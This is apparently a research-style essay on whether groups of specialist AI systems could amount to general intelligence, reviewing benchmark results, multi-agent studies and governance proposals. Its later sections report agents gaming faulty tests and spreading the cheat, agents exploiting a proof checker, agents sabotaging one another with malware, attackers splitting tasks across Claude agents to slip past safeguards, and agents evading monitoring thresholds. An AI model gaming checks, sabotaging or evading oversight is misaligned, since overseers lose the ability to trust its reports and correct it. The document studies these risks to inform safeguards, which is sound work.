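Three other arrangements resemble a patchwork AGI but differ from it in important ways.

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small part of the network sends each piece of the input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system with thousands of experts, which came to specialise in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning during training, though nobody had assigned them subjects. He takes this as evidence that dividing labour is useful even for a task that seems indivisible. But developers train the experts together as parts of one model. An expert that handles a certain kind of phrase can't do anything useful alone, so a mixture-of-experts model that reached AGI would be a single system.

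With *tool use*, one model does the planning and calls on programs that do none. A model with a calculator is better at arithmetic, but the pair is not a society. The distinction between the two is not always clear, because Agent C in the financial example could equally be a document-reading tool. It depends on how much of the difficult thinking happens outside the model in charge.

*Copies of one model* add speed but not necessarily a wider range of skills. A thousand copies could read a thousand contracts at once, but if the model always misreads a certain kind of clause, every copy will misread it. Tomašev and colleagues say the members of a patchwork AGI could be copies, and note that copies might cooperate more easily. But copies need different training, tools or instructions to have complementary skills.

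### Can the coordinator be narrow?

For special-purpose systems to add up to general intelligence, three things have to be true:

- People or machines can divide the tasks into parts that special-purpose systems can do.
- Something can send each part to the right system and combine the results.
- When an unfamiliar task comes along, something can make the missing part.

The success of large organisations is good evidence that tasks can be divided. Drexler points out that knowledge comes in clusters, so a company's chemists can do most of their work without knowing anything about its accounts. Dividing a task works less well when every part depends on the others. For example, whether a lease's repair clause is acceptable may depend on the rent, the length of the lease and what the tenant plans to do with the building. A system that checked each clause separately could therefore approve a lease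 that is bad overall.

Combining the results is harder with narrow systems alone. A coordinator that accepts any request has to understand it, know what each specialist can do, and recognise a bad answer, which sounds very like general intelligence. Drexler replies that managing a project overlaps only slightly with the expertise it uses. The manager of a chemical plant indeed doesn't have to be a good chemist, but does have to understand what the chemist reports, and might have to deal with a strike or a flood the next day.

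Comparisons with companies and markets have the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues mention financial markets, where prices combine what many traders know without anyone being in charge. They think a patchwork AGI might also manage without a central coordinator, with agents buying skills from one another. But every human trader or employee already has general intelligence. A worker who only puts heads on pins would still notice if the factory caught fire. Human organisations therefore show that general minds can achieve more together, but they don't show that narrow ones can become general.

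*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) treats coordination as a separate component that developers can add to existing models. Its evidence is a test of causal reasoning. On the test's safety measure, leading models scored at least 96% on questions about what tends to go together, but between 20% and 75% on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The paper predicts that larger models or more training in reasoning will not bring the two scores within ten points of each other, while a layer that checks the model's reasoning should close most of the gap. If that is right, the coordinator might be simpler than the systems it coordinates. But the layer is added to a language model that is already very broad, so its success wouldn't show that combining narrow systems is enough for general intelligence.

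A weaker version of the argument avoids most of these problems. The coordinator could be a language model that understands almost any request but is unreliable at some things and doesn't retain what it learns from one week to the next. It wouldn't be an AGI, but specialists could make up for what it lacks. This is much more plausible than general intelligence arising from specialists alone, though most of the breadth would come from the coordinator. To find out how much, researchers could replace the coordinator with simple matching software, like the kind Drexler describes, and see which tasks the group could still do.

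Making new services raises a similar difficulty. A collection that can't make them is like Chollet's lookup table, useless at anything not on its list, however large it is. A collection that can make them is able to learn, but how well it learns depends on how much data and time each new service needs. A person starting an unfamiliar job is usually somewhat useful within days. A collection that had to gather thousands of examples first would do badly by Chollet's definition, and it might not be able to check whether a new service worked if the results took years to appear.

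Whatever makes the new parts also has to cope with any task, so it too might need to be a general intelligence. Drexler expects development to be divided up like other work, with one service recommending a design, another choosing the training method and others doing the testing. That should work for a new task that resembles earlier ones. It's less clear that it would have produced Alec Radford's decision to train a model on ordinary text. Narrow development services could have kept improving game-playing programs for years without any of them having the job of suggesting something else.

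## Do combined specialists beat a single general model?

Researchers have now built and tested several of the arrangements that earlier writers could only imagine. In olympiad mathematics, general-purpose language models overtook a pair of special-purpose systems within a year. In robot control, general models now lead one overall ranking, but on some tasks a general model combined with a specialist does much better than either alone. A general model usually directs the other components in the combinations that have worked best recently.

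### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried two special-purpose systems on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither could have done this alone, so the two specialists made up for each other's weaknesses. But neither could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. People also had to translate the problems into formal language first.

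A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, with no separate system for geometry. In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), achieved the full 42 points.

Huawei's perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad suggests that general models have not simply replaced specialists. According to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, Huawei used an agent built for the contest, not a general model. The agent turned each problem into a formal description, reasoned through it in many steps, and used separate tools for algebra and geometric drawing. Xiaohongshu got the same score with a large language model, so a contest-specific system was evidently not the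 only way to reach it.

### General models that control robots

Until recently, general models looked much less likely to overtake specialists in robot control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. Even when a model only had to direct the hand of a robotic arm, the best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months later. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it briefly topped the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models that companies had built only for robots.

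Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated humanoid. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then made ten attempts in rooms it hadn't seen. It succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including all those at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But none of the models tested got any laundry into the washing machine. The test compared language models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they beat specialists.

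Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The language models are still impractical for most work. On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best one completed one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

Playground suggests that AI companies have trained their newest models specifically to control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores would predict, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. If the companies did this, the general model won partly because it received specialist training.

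*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a report by the robotics company Galbot, comes closest to testing the combination argument. It compares Astra alone, the specialised robot model π0.5 alone, and the two together. In the combination, π0.5 proposed a movement, and Astra accepted, changed or replaced it.

| Simulated tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
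|---|---|---|---|
| Ten difficult two-armed tasks that π0.5 had trained for | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten simpler one-armed tasks that were new to π0.5 | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Household jobs with several stages that π0.5 had trained for | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Household jobs with several stages that were new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

The combination did best on the tasks π0.5 had been trained for. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 supplied about 86% of the movement and Astra intervened when something went wrong. On tasks that were new to π0.5, Astra did better without π0.5's suggestions, which seem to have hindered it.

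Each percentage comes from only 25 or 50 attempts. The 16% comes from published results rather than from the same runs, and Galbot chose mostly tasks that were hard for π0.5, which left more room for Astra to help. Berman and colleagues had found a less favourable result with earlier models. When older language models supervised a specialised robot model, it lost most of its performance, and even with the best language models, the pair did somewhat worse overall than the robot model alone. The best language models did help with tasks that the robot model couldn't do by itself.

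### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general case against hand-built systems in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but that general methods able to use increasing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did far better. In chess, attempts to program human strategy lost out to machines that searched enormous numbers of moves. Go, speech recognition and computer vision later followed much the same pattern.

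A team of specialists usually has a good deal of human understanding built into it, because someone has to decide how to divide the work. A designer may send geometry to one program and algebra to another, but some problems need both. If Sutton is right, a system that learns how to divide the work should eventually beat one whose designers divided it in advance.

However, Sutton's argument is about how systems should learn, not how many tasks they can do. A program that teaches itself Go by playing millions of games follows his advice but can only play Go. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which learned from past weather data, is also narrow. AFP reported in November 2026 that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Those comparisons are with other forecasting systems, but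 a language model that needed to know where a storm was going would do better to look up the forecast than to work it out.

Specialists also do much better on tasks that need constant, fast adjustment. In another of Galbot's tests, a simulated robot hand had to keep turning a cylinder between its fingers. A small network trained for that one task kept the cylinder close to the right angle 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. When Astra had to plan every movement of a walking robot, 30 seconds of walking took 250 requests averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of waiting. This was possible only because the simulation paused while Astra reasoned. Astra never reached the goal, while a specialist reached it in 13 seconds.

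Better harnesses may not close this gap soon. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that Astra comes close to perfect on many separate robot benchmarks when it has a good harness and enough time to act. The remaining problems include carrying skills from one task to another, recovering from failures, and doing all this quickly and cheaply enough for real use.

### Groups of agents in controlled tests

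Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 set-ups to find out when a group of language-model agents beats one. They compared five designs:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and software joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, one agent divides the work, monitors the others and combines their results.
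- In a decentralised group, every agent discusses the task with every other.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to one another.

All five setups had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so the agents in a group had to split a budget that a single agent could use alone. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate for the best and worst groups.

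| Kind of task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change over all the groups and tasks was −0.3%, so groups were about as likely to hurt as to help.

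Financial analysis suited groups because its parts were separate. One agent could read the news while another read official filings and a third looked at the company's operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory. Sending messages to each other took effort that a single agent could have spent on the task.

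Groups also tended to stop helping once a single agent could already do about 45% of the tasks. Better models will pass 45% on more kinds of work, which weakens the case that groups will stay ahead. But some groups did better than a single agent at office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The best models in Kim and colleagues' main results were of GPT-5's generation, though they found the same designs preferable when they tried newer models.

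They report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised groups by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra work the mistakes caused. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

Later work mostly agrees that groups of agents are often not worth their extra cost. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat groups at a much lower cost. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications, and each agent had the least text to process when there were about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination overhead kept growing. The experiment measured the amount of processing, so it doesn't show that eight agents write the best software.

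In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied why groups of agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they examined more than 1,600 records of agents working in groups and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which describes a smaller set of records, attributes 42% of the failures to how people specified the system or the task, 37% to agents misunderstanding or working against one another, and 21% to poor checking. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models wouldn't be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. But a single agent can also receive vague instructions or fail to check its work, so only the 37% clearly results from working in a group.

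None of these experiments quite tests whether specialists could add up to AGI. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools and studied how agents communicate, so they didn't test what happens when each agent can do something the others can't. Their results are good evidence about the overhead of coordination but much weaker evidence about what specialists could add, which Galbot's robot tests measure more directly.

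### Ten steps and a checker

Suppose that ten specialists each do one step of a job, and each gets its step right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole job comes out right 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. Now add a checker that examines each step and sends it back once if it finds a mistake. The chance that a step ends up right is

p + (1 − p) × c × r

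- p is the chance that the step is right the first time, here 95%.
- c is the share of mistakes that the checker catches.
- r is the chance that the second attempt succeeds.

For simplicity, assume that the checker never rejects correct work:

| Mistakes caught | Second attempts that succeed | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | No second attempts | 60% |
| 50% | 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% |
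| 99% | 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 50% | 76% |

A checker that catches 90% of mistakes therefore raises the success rate from 60% to 93%. If it also rejects 10% of correct work, the rate is 89%. Checking only the finished job, and starting over if the checker finds a mistake, gives 81%.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a group made of copies. If a step failed because it was beyond the model, a second attempt will probably fail too. A checker based on the same model may also miss the mistakes that the model tends to make. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do each small step and accepting the answer they agree on. With three independent agents and a majority vote, the ten steps would again succeed about 93% of the time, but less often if the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

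There is a good argument for combining a language model with at least one kind of specialist. A program that only checks formal proofs doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, so it can be a much better checker than a second language model, though no such program exists for most work.

The arithmetic doesn't generally favour groups over single models, because a single model can also check each step before starting the next. A group has an advantage only if its checker notices mistakes that the worker would have missed.

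### A general model that makes its own specialists

A general model can also build specialists when it needs them. ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox, an isolated place to run code, while it played the ARC-AGI-3 games. For each game, Astra wrote its own tools, including programs that read the board, predicted what would happen next and searched for a good plan.

In one maze game, Astra started with a program that found routes. When it discovered that guards could fight, it wrote a second program for combat, and then a third to predict where patrols would go. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Each program was strictly special-purpose, since it was useful only in that game.

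This resembles Drexler's idea of a collection of AI services that develops any service it lacks, except that one broad model did all the development. This approach also avoids the difficulty of dividing the work in advance, because Astra wrote the combat program only after meeting the guards.

Astra had scored 99.9% under other conditions without a sandbox, so the tools weren't essential to its success. ARC Prize also points out that the model and its tools together produced the results with the sandbox, and that its human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. The example therefore shows that a general model can make specialists, but not how much they help it.

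Making a specialist is harder when it has to learn from experience. Berman and colleagues gave earlier language models a graphics processor and four hours to train small networks to control robots. On simpler control problems, nearly all the models did worse by training a network than by writing an ordinary control program. GPT-5.4 was an exception on an invented pinball game, where it was the only model to train a good player consistently. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. A general model that can write a maze solver in minutes may still depend on people to collect the data and run the training for a system that controls robotic hands well.

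### Were Drexler's critics right?

Drexler forecast that AI services would come before a single superintelligent agent, and that such an agent would then add little. Several people doubted this. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo also expected AI services to become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did, but he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like one goal-directed agent.

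That looks like a good prediction. Chess programs and AlphaFold became superhuman at their tasks before any general model did, and a single model has since replaced many separate products for translation, programming and answering questions. When that model runs as an agent, its user sets one goal and rarely knows which tools it used.

Rohin Shah, who summarized Drexler's report in 2019, disagreed that services could do any task as well as an AGI, because unified agents seemed to work better. Kim and colleagues offer a possible reason. A single agent can refer to everything it has done so far, while members of a group have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. This loss matters a great deal in planning but much less in research that can be split into separate parts. Shah's objection is therefore probably right for work whose parts all depend on one another, such as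 negotiating a lease, and weaker for work such as gathering facts about a company.

The writer Gwern Branwen makes a related case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen distinguishes a tool AI, which gives people information and leaves the action to them, from an agent AI, which acts by itself. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to win out over tools.

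One economic limit on combining people with AI systems is that the work people still do restricts how much faster the whole job can get, as in AI research. People may also stop being useful to the team. When grandmasters first teamed up with chess programs, they chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs chose most of the moves, and teams increasingly lost because a human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

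Branwen's second reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. It can also choose only to answer, as a tool does, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Much of this has come true, since AI companies now sell agents that do whole jobs. But it is only a partial objection to Drexler, because some of his services also act, such as self-driving cars. A system can also act independently without being general. A program that trades shares all day without asking anyone is an agent by Branwen's definition, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as booking a holiday.

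### When a combination could come first

The idea that narrow systems alone will add up to general intelligence has the least support. One of the best examples of combining them, DeepMind's 2024 pairing of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, didn't cover all the subjects in a school mathematics contest. General models outperformed the pair within a year, and nobody has built a collection of purely narrow systems that can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as those models.

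The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a general model with good specialists can do things it can't yet do reliably alone. Galbot's two-armed robots are the clearest example. The advantage may be temporary, because Astra already did better without help on tasks the specialist hadn't trained for, and AI companies can add a specialist's training to their next model. But specialists that are very fast or cheap could remain useful indefinitely, just as people still use calculators for sums they could do on paper.

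This leaves room for the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe, but whether it arrives before any single model qualifies as AGI depends on what the best general models still lack. If the main gap is quick, precise movement or forecasting from unusual data, a specialist can probably fill it sooner than a new general model can. If the main gap is learning a new job over several months, adding specialists won't help until somebody builds one that can do this on another system's behalf, which no existing specialist can.

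## What would change if general ability belonged to a group of systems?

If general ability appeared first in a combination of systems, the usual tests might not detect it. Most tests cover one model at a time, and every system in the combination could fail them. A developer that thinks it has built an AGI can test it further, change it or delay its release. If the systems belonged to several companies, nobody could do this for the whole group, and each company could truthfully say that it had not built an AGI.

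### Three failures and a pass

Suppose that a test of general ability has three parts, and the pass mark is 80% on each. With invented scores, three agents might do as follows:

| Part of the test | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Group, if every task goes to the best member | Group, if one task in ten goes to another member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 95% | 40% | 30% | 95% | 89% |
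| Drafting contracts | 50% | 90% | 45% | 90% | 86% |
| Following instructions from a month ago | 20% | 35% | 85% | 85% | 79% |

Each agent fails two parts, but the group passes as long as every task reaches the right agent. If one task in ten goes to the wrong agent, the group narrowly fails. Better software for assigning tasks could therefore let the group pass without any change to the agents.

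Whether the group qualifies also depends on which systems belong to it. If Agent C left, the group would fail because the best remaining score on the third part would be 35%. It would also fail if C's owner replaced C with a cheaper version that scored 75%. The group could therefore stop being an AGI and become one again within a few months as its members changed.

Real tasks are harder to divide, because many need several abilities at once. To draft a contract according to last month's instructions, B would have to get the instructions from C and understand them. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites research on human groups whose members together had all the information they needed but failed to combine it. It also warns that more capable agents don't necessarily form a more capable group.

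Evaluators could test the whole group, as *Superminds Test* (2026) recommends. It cites a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, in which a single factor predicted how well a group of people would do on many kinds of task. That factor depended more on the members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on their individual ability. If AI agents are similar, their individual scores will be a poor guide to what they can do together. *Just aware enough* (2026) similarly argues that testing one drone reveals little about a swarm, but it cautions against treating every collection of AI components as a single agent.

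Testers can't try every combination, though. A hundred agents can form 161,700 groups of three. Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, suggest monitoring which agents regularly exchange a lot of work, and whether the hardest tasks that groups complete are getting harder. Heavy traffic is weak evidence of general ability, because the work may be routine, such as exchanging invoices, but it could help testers decide which groups to examine. The monitors would need records from several companies, and would have to keep track of agents while their owners copied, deleted and restarted them.

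As of August 2026, companies had done little testing of groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson reviewed system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and found only some basic group tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition. Groups aren't always much more capable than agents working separately. When Anthropic had agents search for security flaws in software, a coordinated group found about as many as separate agents that processed the same amount of text.

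### The case for bounded services

Drexler argued that people could control a collection of AI services more easily than a single AGI with its own goals. Acquiring money or preventing people from switching it off wouldn't help a translation service finish a document. Training it to be more efficient should make it use fewer resources. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates the idea with a future version of Google Translate that handles puns in hundreds of languages better than any person, but is still only a translation app.

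Services would also give people more places to intervene. Engineers could test each service separately, limit the information it receives and replace it if it fails. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler compares this to how people organise large projects, such as a flight to the Moon. Several AI systems would propose plans, others would criticise the plans, and people would choose one. Other systems would then carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets.

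The services could defeat this arrangement by working together against the people in charge. Drexler thinks designers can make that unlikely by giving the services opposing roles, different training and limited ways to communicate. People could then trust the results without trusting every service.

### Misuse, overseers and unplanned results

Drexler's 2019 report includes a chapter on the risks of AI services, among them help for criminals and more addictive products. A bounded task can be part of a harmful project, and dividing up the project can hide its purpose. Anderson describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. The safeguards failed because they didn't link the tasks to one another. The attackers benefited from the same division of labour that Drexler counts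 on for safety. He hopes that AI services will also help people detect and resist such attacks.

Ngo expects companies to remove people from the arrangement because people slow it down. If one AI gives better strategic advice than the chief executive, and another carries it out better than the staff, the owners have little reason to keep those people. They might then combine the services into one system and give it an unlimited goal, such as maximising share value. The system's overseer might have to follow a plan for years, so its task would no longer be bounded in any useful sense.

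Drexler accepts much of this. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that services would make such agents easier to build. He expected somebody to build one unless others prevented it, but hoped that by then people would have very capable services to help contain the agent.

Ngo's worry about overseers has become more relevant since 2019, because a general model now directs the specialists in many of the best combinations. However, people usually give these models a particular job and expect them to stop when it is done, which is still closer to Drexler's services than to a system that pursues one goal indefinitely.

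Groups can also produce results that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. Each program's task was to set a profitable price, and the programs didn't send each other messages. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, several agents worked on the same code with instructions to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with malware. Converting code is a narrow task, so a limited goal isn't enough to prevent conflict when agents share a workspace.

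### How one cheat spread

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether agents would learn to cheat from one another. He ran 17 preregistered experiments, recording the design and planned analysis of each beforehand. They involved six frontier models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and 20,111 agent sessions, with an agent counted again for each round of a longer experiment. About 80% of the sessions used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

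Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Its instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to say so if the task was impossible. An honest agent had to submit code that failed or explain why it couldn't finish. An agent cheated if, for example, it made its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16, where each agent could see its teammates' earlier code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

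The comparison between 7% and 94% exaggerates the influence of teammates, because the team instructions also contained a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated without seeing anybody else's work. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid kept the instructions the same and changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

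| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even with the fairer comparison, one example had a large effect. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts, and it reported the faulty test every time. So cheating doesn't inevitably spread in groups of language models, and differences in training may explain part of the contrast. Vaid cites a study of earlier models that found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one good result doesn't show that a company has solved the problem.

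To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of the cheating may have had a cause other than cheating neighbours, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail.

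Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the reviewed cheats copied them. This matters for Drexler's plan to have services check one another, because the reviewer rejected almost every cheat but still left working examples where other agents could find them. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat was much more useful if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

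Vaid's results show that a test of one agent can badly underestimate how often the same model will break a rule in a group. They don't show that groups develop goals of their own, or that agents would spread other kinds of misconduct as readily. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and every network consisted of copies of Luna. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not, but when the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated.

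Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are little help in estimating how often one would appear in ordinary use. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case at Google DeepMind in which cheating began unprompted among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and others learned to exploit it from a library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof.

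### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade work inside a market with built-in safeguards. They think this could make a group easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe messages and payments between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a model. They want several layers of protection, since any one of them might fail. Most of the layers that deal with whole groups are still proposals, though some have familiar counterparts:

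| Safeguard | How it would work | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded market | Agents trade in a controlled environment, with checks on everything that enters or leaves | Sandboxes for individual agents; the full market is a proposal |
| Identity | Each agent has an identifier that nobody can forge, linked to its legal owner | The cryptography; the register of agents is a proposal |
| Reputation | Agents that break the rules lose access to work and forfeit a deposit | Ratings and deposits for human traders; the agent version is a proposal |
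| Audit | A record that nobody can alter lets investigators trace harm to its source | Ordinary software logs; a shared record for the market is a proposal |
| Emergency halts | Software slows or stops trading when activity looks dangerous | Trading halts on stock exchanges; early work on versions for agents |
| Joint responsibility | The law treats a group of agents as one body | Company law for firms; no settled equivalent for groups of agents |

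Vaid's experiments tested one part of this on a small scale. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the cheater had been penalised. A later audit is therefore useful, but it may come too late to stop the cheat from spreading. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before a system labels any work as accepted.

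A bounded market also loses much of its value if it is completely closed off. An agent that can't send an invoice or order a part isn't much use to a business, but each connection to the outside gives a dangerous group of agents another way to act. People could approve every important action, but checking 10,000 requests an hour at a minute each would take 167 people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the default as agents taking part in the human economy with no boundary.

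Responsibility would also be hard to assign, because the agents might have different owners. Suppose that one agent misreads a bakery's accounts, a second uses the figures to forecast its profits, and a third recommends a loan that the bakery can't repay. If a consulting firm had made these mistakes, the bank could sue the firm without working out which employee was most at fault. If the agents had found one another through a market, there might be three owners and no firm to sue. Tomašev and colleagues suggest creating a legal equivalent of a firm for such groups, and requiring insurance with higher premiums for riskier agents.

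Detecting an AGI within the market is further from practice. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* sets out a detailed design for governing agents, but acknowledges that the design monitors only individual agents and pairs of agents, and cannot recognise a larger group that is becoming an AGI. Fixed warning levels might not work for long, since agents could learn to stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some of the measures to be secret and change over time.

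Safety checks can also make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose one without them, particularly when the harm would fall on somebody else. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful owners charge more, and fees for agents that impose costs on others. But they admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance, and a certificate is worth paying for only if the estimate behind it is reasonably good.
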